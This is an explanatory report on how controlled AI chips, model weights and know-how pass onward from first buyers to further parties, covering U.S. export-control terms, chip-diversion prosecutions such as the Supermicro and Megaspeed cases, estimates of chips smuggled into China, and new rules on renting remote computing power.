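# Onward Transfer of Controlled AI Technology to Further States and Non-State Actors

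## What counts as onward transfer

Onward transfer occurs when the party that first received restricted technology passes it to another party, often one that the original supplier never approved. In artificial intelligence (AI), the technology consists mainly of advanced chips, the models trained and run on them, and the knowledge needed to make either. Governments restrict some of it because a chip that trains a medical model can also train a military one. They do this mostly through export controls, which are rules on what may leave a country and who may receive it. These controls are strongest at the moment of sale. Once a buyer abroad has the goods, the supplier's government depends on the buyer's promises and on whatever it can find out. Suppliers of nuclear, missile and drone technology have faced the same weakness for decades.

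In the simplest chain, supplier A, acting under its government's rules, makes the first transfer by providing a controlled item to recipient B. B then makes an onward transfer by passing the item to C, the further recipient. If C supplies somebody else, that is also an onward transfer. B can also make an onward transfer by letting C use the item over a network, giving C a copy, or teaching C how to make one.

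Under this definition, B can make an onward transfer without breaking a rule, since A's government may have approved the resale. Diversion is the narrower term for sending an item to a buyer, place or use that the government has not authorised. For example, National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) mentions the alleged movement of chips to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of the chip designer Nvidia.

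Theft directly from A is a first transfer without A's consent. The thief takes B's place in the chain, and onward transfer starts only if the thief sells or shares what it took. Theft from B by C counts as onward transfer, even if B was careful and unwilling, because it is a risk created by supplying B. Independent development by C falls outside the definition because nothing came to C through B. Real programmes often combine independent work with technology received through B, and then only the received part counts. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is a borderline case because C gains some of the model's abilities but none of its files.

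These boundaries matter because a remedy that works in one case may not work in another. Better security at A's premises would stop a theft there but not a resale by B. Conditions on B's purchase might prevent the resale, but they would not constrain a country that designs its own chips.

### What can travel

A's hold on the technology after the first transfer depends heavily on what it supplied.

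| What travels | Does B lose it by passing it on? | Can A revoke it? | Can anyone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Yes | Not the hardware; A can refuse further sales and support | Partly, through shipping papers, serial numbers and inspections |
| Remote access (use of chips over a network) | Only the capacity C uses, while C uses it | Through the operator, who can end the service at once | Through customer records, if they show who stands behind the customer |
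| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | No | No, once C holds a copy | Rarely; copying leaves B's files as they were |
| Know-how | No | No | Rarely; a conversation leaves no physical trace |
| Finished military systems | Yes, though B may be able to build more | Not the weapon; A can withhold spare parts and updates | Often, through inventories and recovered wreckage |

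How far a technology can spread depends most on whether B gives anything up by passing it on. A data centre that resells a thousand chips has a thousand fewer, and resale alone can never put more chips into circulation than A sold. Model weights are a file that B can copy for C and C can copy for others, so the number of holders has no limit. B does lose exclusivity, which gives a company that makes its money by selling access to a model a good commercial reason to guard the file.

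Revocation works well only where a provider still runs the service. On June 12, 2026 the American Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so through an unpublished letter, and access to Fable returned on July 1, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The department could not have cut off access this way if foreign customers had already held the weights on their own machines. Hardware is nearly as hard to recall. When the department restated its chip rules in May 2026, it told data centres that might hold unlicensed chips that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using them, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026). Had it ordered them to switch the chips off, it would still have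 needed the operators' cooperation.

Technology is harder to trace when it moves in less physical forms. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) illustrates this with three examples. A disc containing controlled software crosses a border like any other parcel. Controlled data in an email crosses without a customs officer seeing it. At a training workshop abroad, the technology is transferred through the instructor's knowledge. Export-control officials call the email and the workshop intangible transfers, and both can leave an investigator with little evidence that a transfer took place.

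### The legal vocabulary

American export law supplies most of the terms used for AI, because so much of the world's advanced computing depends on American chips. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the law's two main branches. The State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Dual-use goods are civilian products that also have military or other dangerous applications. BIS lists the dual-use goods it controls on the Commerce Control List, but American products that are not on it can still need a licence because of who will use them, or for what.

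An export ordinarily takes an item out of the United States. In *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), BIS defines a re-export as sending an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another, physically or electronically. Goods that only pass through a country count as going to their final destination. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (BIS, 2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Most onward transfers of physical goods are therefore either re-exports or in-country transfers.

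The legal categories do not match onward transfer exactly. A company that moves its own chips from weather forecasting to weapons design has made an in-country transfer, because the end use has changed, but it has passed nothing to anyone else. Remote access is the opposite case. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, but it changed this position for advanced chips in November 2026. Under the earlier advice, C could receive the full benefit of a controlled chip without a re-export in the legal sense.

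A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and it can carry conditions about what B does next. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. National Law Review lists the conditions, one of which limits onward transfer by requiring cloud companies to commit not to transfer model weights trained on the chips.

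American jurisdiction also extends to some goods that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings certain items made abroad with American technology or software under the EAR. One version covers advanced chips. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip falls in the most tightly controlled class if its total processing performance (TPP), the American regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in this class if its performance density is at least 5.92. A separate version applies to particular customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that when BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on a restricted list,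 foreign factories needed an American licence to send them the chips they had ordered.

That restricted list is the Entity List, a register of named foreign organisations and people. In most cases, BIS requires a licence to re-export or transfer to them any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes Country Group D:5 as the countries under American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Entity List works by name and Country Group D:5 by nationality, which matters when a company from an embargoed country operates somewhere else.

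Arms sales use an older control, in which the supplier normally makes the buyer promise to ask for consent before giving or selling the weapon to anyone else, which arms exporters call retransfer. According to the Federal Register (2016), the ITAR and the EAR both cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers by Americans and foreigners, but they often use different words for similar things, or the same words differently. A consent clause gives the supplier a say over who receives the weapon before it is transferred. After a transfer, enforcing the clause depends on whether the supplier is willing to punish the buyer, which may be an ally.

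### Where AI software escapes the lists

One government's controls leave a gap whenever B's own government has none. The members of four multilateral regimes try to narrow this gap by agreeing on common control lists and writing them into national law. The regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. An onward transfer may then need approval from a second government. For example, a German company that resells American equipment may need permission from Berlin as well as Washington because, as Bromley and Maletta note, firms in the European Union must comply with American re-export controls in addition to European ones.

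For AI the second checkpoint is often missing, because the lists describe products and AI is usually a method. The lists name some items outright. According to a 2026 backgrounder by Kolja Brockmann for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), other software is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Other technology, meaning specific technical information, is controlled if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. An algorithm, a training data set or a finished model could in principle meet either test.

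Most components of an AI model are not controlled on their own. Brockmann reasons that a basic machine-learning algorithm has too many uses to be "required" for any one of them, even where the finished model would need a licence. Training data is more likely to be controlled once developers select and label it for a purpose, because the labels indicate what the model is for. A data set of annotated tank images is therefore easier to classify than a general collection of photographs. Many arms producers commission their own data, which also makes classification easier. A general model sold off the shelf gives a licensing officer much less evidence of its intended use, and a model in the public domain is generally exempt regardless of its capabilities.

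Catch-all controls cover items that are not on a control list. In the multilateral standards that SIPRI describes, they apply to end uses in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, and to military end uses in places under a United Nations arms embargo. China is under an American arms embargo but not a United Nations one, so the military end-use control might not cover a general-purpose model bound for a Chinese weapons laboratory.

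Adding AI directly to the control lists has proved awkward. In 2020 the United States tried to control software for analysing geospatial imagery, defined partly by its use of a deep convolutional neural network to detect objects. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that American companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this merely described a standard image-classification technique. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was broader. It required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and covered even those trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. BIS stopped enforcing the rule within months and formally rescinded it, including the weight controls, in November 2026, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) records. The letter to Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can still act against a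 particular model. But a recipient deciding whether it may pass weights to a third party now has no general American rule on weights to consult.

### Three hard cases

If a company with a Chinese parent buys American chips for a data centre in a country whose local firms may buy them freely, the chips go directly from the United States to the buyer, and American law treats the sale as a first transfer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm itself operates. Under the Entity List, by contrast, a legally separate subsidiary historically did not inherit its parent's listing. In 2025 BIS adopted a rule to cover foreign firms at least half owned by listed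 parties, counting their stakes together, but National Law Review reports that BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027.

Onward transfer begins when the parent obtains the subsidiary's chips, time on them, or a model trained with them. A subsidiary that serves only local customers has passed nothing on. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because an outsider can seldom see which engineers in a corporate group are logging in. The headquarters rule avoids that problem by assuming at the point of sale that onward transfer will occur.

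An engineer who changes employer carries A's technology onward if she learned the details of A's controlled process while working for B and then uses them at C. Taking only her general skill in machine learning does not count, even if C hired her for a weapons programme. The legal test of "required" information draws much the same line, but an example from Kim shows how hard that line can be to apply. An engineer who knows the ordinary civilian methods of anomaly detection writes software that spots faults in equipment for producing controlled materials. The methods were publicly available, but their application to that equipment becomes a matter for export control.

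American law also places the transfer at a different moment than this report does. Under BIS's definition, releasing controlled technology or source code abroad to a national of another country is itself a "deemed" re-export, subject to some exceptions. The re-export can therefore happen on an engineer's first day at B, when a colleague shows her the files, and her nationality determines the destination country. This report treats a foreign employee working inside B as part of B, and onward transfer happens when C benefits from what she knows.

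In the last case, B uses controlled software to improve a weapon and sells the weapon to a third state, C. If the software runs inside the weapon, C has received a copy. That is onward transfer even if encryption stops C from reading the code, because C can now use it. If B used the software only at the design stage, C gets a better weapon but not the means to design another. This is more accurately described as the transfer of a finished military system that A's software helped to improve. The foreign direct product rule takes the opposite approach, since it can bring a product under American control because of the tools used to make it. That approach is sensible for enforcement, but it would overstate how far a capability has spread, since C can fire the weapon but cannot adapt the software to anything else.

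A's licence may offer little protection in either version. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a daytime surveillance model, trained on public colour images, to night-time use using only a set of infrared pictures. B could adapt a civilian object detector in a similar way and fit it to a drone, and the end use it declared to A would still have been true on the day of the sale.

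## Diversion of AI chips through intermediaries

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and most of the public evidence on onward transfer in AI comes from efforts to evade that restriction. American court records describe roughly the same route in case after case. A front company buys chips, or servers containing them, and tells the seller that it will use them itself. The shipping papers name that company, or another buyer in a country where the goods can be sent without a licence. A broker then has the goods repacked and sends them to a customer in China.

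A check at the point of sale can miss diversion through intermediaries because the first transfer looks lawful. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution in which shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their paperwork appeared valid and, according to prosecutors, neither destination required a licence at the time. The Commerce Department has required a licence for both countries since November 2026, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

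### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The indictment does not name it, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

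The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* outlines the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

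Most accounts of the case cite two figures. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors do not say that all of them went to China. The other figure, at least $510 million, covers only American-assembled servers that prosecutors say reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total value of servers diverted to China is probably well above $510 million. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes a passage from the indictment alleging that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch therefore assumes that the defendants diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth.

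Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. When Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the auditors allegedly saw dummy servers, non-working replicas set up in a rented warehouse. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers.

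The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the replicas. Prosecutors say Sun answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Serial numbers and inspections are supposed to make hardware easier to trace than software. If the allegations are true, the defendants used both as false evidence that the servers were still in the warehouse.

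Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. The plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against the other two men, and no jury has yet tested the prosecutors' figures.

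Liaw has pleaded not guilty and his trial has not begun. The judge first set it for November 2, 2026. In June, a lawyer for Liaw disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, whose response could produce documents useful to the defence. The trial was then moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). In December, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large.

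Supermicro says the three accused deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors in May 2026 that nobody at the company besides the three was involved, according to Gerut (2026). After an independent review, the company said in August that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

There is less evidence about who received the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a company in Thailand received the servers, which then went to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

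### Megaspeed

The suspicion about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is based mainly on a gap in its inventory. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, leaving roughly 50,000 unaccounted for.

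Such a gap can have innocent explanations. Some chips might have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China. Epoch also believes that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies, so the two cases should not involve the same chips.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, so for about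 seventeen months Nvidia refused to sell to the company while the government had not formally restricted it by name.

The listing also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Officials will presume that any licence application should be denied. The Commerce Department cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Megaspeed says it complies with all relevant laws, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

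Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has questioned whether Megaspeed's listing will have much effect. The department left out a designation called Footnote 4, which applies the customer-specific version of the foreign direct product rule. McGuire argues that this matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of Nvidia's AI chips. BIS disagrees, saying that shipping any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made. BIS seems to be right about the most powerful chips, because the version of the rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The omission could still matter for weaker chips.

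### The smaller cases

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges in 2025. The company had been inactive for a decade until October 2024, when it began buying chips from a North Carolina supplier. Over the next seven months it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu's paperwork described the goods as ordinary computer equipment. One shipment went through Singapore to Hong Kong, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China in all.

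Prosecutors in Hsu's case traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to companies and people linked to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). On that account, the front company was spending its customers' money from the start and was never an independent buyer later persuaded to resell. Prosecutors would not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved or what the chips were for.

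Other cases began as accusations of a similar kind:

- In late 2025 prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Agents had seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from New Jersey warehouses. They separately charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them to conceal the destination.
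- In a case in Tampa, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, served as the buyer for GPUs bound for China.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company for shipment through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).
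- In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

EconoTimes compared five of the American prosecutions, including the Supermicro case, and counted 14 defendants. The cases led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to one ruling that excluded key evidence. A case's inclusion in a list of smuggling incidents therefore doesn't reliably show whether prosecutors can prove it.

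### How many chips reached China

In a study published in April 2026, Epoch estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Epoch puts a 90% probability on the true figure being between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, they would provide most of China's.

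This estimate is based on two separate calculations. One counts chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch calls diversion, and the other counts chips on sale in China, which it calls resale. Successfully smuggled chips should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation for each calculation, repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain quantities and recording the spread of the results.

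Epoch's count of diverted chips begins with twelve reported cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to Supermicro with about 80,000. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents, since newer models such as the B200 each count as more than one H100. Supermicro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) make up roughly nine tenths of the H100-equivalent total, and one of those two cases is based on an inventory gap.

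Epoch then discounts the count, using the ranges already described for Supermicro and Megaspeed and assuming that reports are about 80% accurate. It scales the result up for undiscovered smuggling, with a central guess that journalists or investigators have found about 25% of diverted chips. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters more than any other number in this calculation. Its effect is visible in a simplified version that replaces Epoch's random draws with the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases add up to about 190,000. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling, and dividing that by the detection rate gives the total:

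| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The same evidence thus supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch acknowledges this uncertainty but reports it inconsistently. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

Little direct evidence supports the 25% detection rate. Epoch based it on rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than, for example, drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This argument is sensible, but a fixed rate works badly when a few very large schemes dominate the total. If the Supermicro indictment had still been under seal, the simplified calculation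 at 25% would have given about 270,000 instead of 600,000. Another discovery on that scale would raise the estimate again, even if no more chips had been smuggled.

Epoch's second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters could investigate this market fairly openly because selling the restricted chips is legal in China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found a similar number. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers would have sold some 1,600 chips each in 2024, or roughly 120,000 in total.

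Epoch makes two adjustments to this. First, it allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025. During those months the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of other chips. Second, Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and scales up to include the rest. The median estimate based on resale is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

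To combine the two calculations, Epoch repeatedly takes one random result from each and averages the pair, giving more weight to diversion because indictments supply specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is close to the higher of the two figures because both distributions have a long tail of very large values, which pull a pair's average up further than low values can pull it down.

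Averaging also narrows the interval, giving a combined lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than that of either calculation. This narrowing is justified to the extent that the two sets of evidence are independent, but they partly overlap. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on Epoch's resale list, and some of the chips on sale in 2025 may have been Supermicro's. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, a somewhat stronger claim than its own diversion interval supports.

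### Earlier estimates

Epoch's result is higher than two earlier ones, but not by much. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their 90% interval ran from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, took the CNAS figure as his starting point and projected it through 2025. Epoch sets out the three side by side:

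| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly figures do not add up exactly to the totals because they are central values from simulations.

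Epoch's total is about 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, ChinaTalk assumed mostly H100s, while Epoch assumed that about half were the newer B200 and B300. Later evidence favours Epoch on this point. The Supermicro indictment describes diverted B200s, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available restricted chip in China.

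The broad agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale calculation uses CNAS's structure and several of its ranges. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would share the mistake. Epoch's diversion count is a more independent check, but it depends on the detection rate.

### Purchases and shipments in public records

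In September 2026, C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, published findings from a search of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for named restricted chips (C4ADS 2026). This method can identify particular buyers and shipments, but it does not estimate the total number of chips diverted.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. This evidence is useful because most prosecutions reveal little about end users and Epoch's count omits them. The records do not show what the institutions did with the chips.

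In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that travelled through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, about 0.5% of what Company-1 spent on servers. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

These small totals are compatible with Epoch's much larger one because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and its search of Chinese records covered about half a year. The search would have missed a shipment labelled "adapter modules", as some of Hsu's were. C4ADS therefore concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The records cannot show by how much, but they do establish that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese institutions in early 2026.

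### Nvidia's response

Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He insisted that the company had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted its products. He said the leaks happened further along a complicated supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling in the Megaspeed case but was still investigating.

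The Supermicro case fits this account fairly well, because Nvidia's chips went into another company's servers and the alleged deception took place between that company and its buyer. Megaspeed fits less well, since Epoch cites reporting that it bought partly from Nvidia directly. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after being unable to inspect some shipments, Huang told the senators. By then Megaspeed had been importing for about two years. Lawmakers from both parties have been sceptical. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after questioning him in private. None of this proves that Nvidia knew where the chips were going.

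Smuggled servers lack the manufacturer's support, which is a commercial reason to expect smuggling to stay limited. Data centres need repairs and software updates, and a supplier can refuse both to an unauthorised user. This surely reduces what a smuggled server is worth, but it has not removed the demand. Epoch reports that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Buyers who pay that much presumably expect to keep the machines running without official help, or to get help through the front company.

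### Onward to Russia and Iran

Evidence on diversion to Russia and Iran is much more limited. Epoch's estimate covers only China, and the shipments that C4ADS traced ended in mainland China or Hong Kong. The prosecutions described above also concern Chinese customers. None of these sources includes even a rough count of advanced AI chips in Russia or Iran.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Supermicro violated export controls on Iran, another embargoed country, before the present case. The earlier violation is not evidence that the chips now under restriction went to Iran.

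The absence of cases does not prove that no chips have gone to Russia or Iran. The brokers who supply Chinese customers could in principle serve others, and a search for billion-dollar schemes could easily miss a purchase of a few dozen chips. The evidence on China tends to stop at the first Chinese buyer, and often before that. If such a buyer resold chips to Russia or Iran, the resale would take place outside the American supply chain, where neither Nvidia's inventory checks nor a Commerce Department inspection in Southeast Asia would be likely to reveal it.

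## Renting computing power in third countries

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips without smuggling them. It can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. Until November 2026 this appeared to be legal as long as the data centre was outside China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips in the mid-2020s, as operators built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but a company that could rent had little reason to risk smuggling.

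### Rental and possession

Whether renting out a chip counts as transferring it depends on the purpose of the restriction. The American government mainly wants to limit access to computing power, because companies can use it to train models that help with weapons development or cyber-espionage. A renter gets that power in full, so remote access is a form of onward transfer even though no hardware moves. If the purpose were instead to stop Chinese engineers from taking the chips apart, rental would transfer nothing.

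Rental still leaves the owner with more control than a sale would, because the operator can cut off access. The operator's logs also record how many chips an account used and for how long, though not necessarily what the model is for.

Closing a customer's account is much less effective once a training run is over. Suppose C rents 2,000 chips for three months, trains a model and downloads the weights. If the operator then learns who C is and closes the account, C loses access to the chips but keeps the model, and can run it elsewhere or pass it on. If C had rented the chips only to run a model for its own users, closing the account would have interrupted the service. The operator can also rent the same chips to other customers afterwards, so four customers taking three months each could train four models in a year on one set of chips.

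### The law before November 2026

Before the new rule, the legality of rental depended on the 2023 headquarters rule. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes one part of that rule as covering chips supplied "to or for" a company with a Chinese parent. BIS did not say whether a chip installed in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese company was "for" that company, though its long-standing advice on computing services suggested that the chip was not.

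Congress considered closing the gap by statute. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, argued that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and the House passed his bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for it, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra authority.

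BIS now says that the 2023 control covered some rentals all along. Under this interpretation, a chip is exported "for" a Chinese company if that company is the buyer, directly or indirectly, or if it remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule, as now interpreted, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

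The old advice and the new reading are technically consistent, because the advice was about the rental service and the new reading is about the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre. But a company that relied on the advice in 2024 could hardly have guessed that BIS would later object to the shipment.

### How the new rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS released it on November 16, 2026, and it came into force on November 19. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule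 and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

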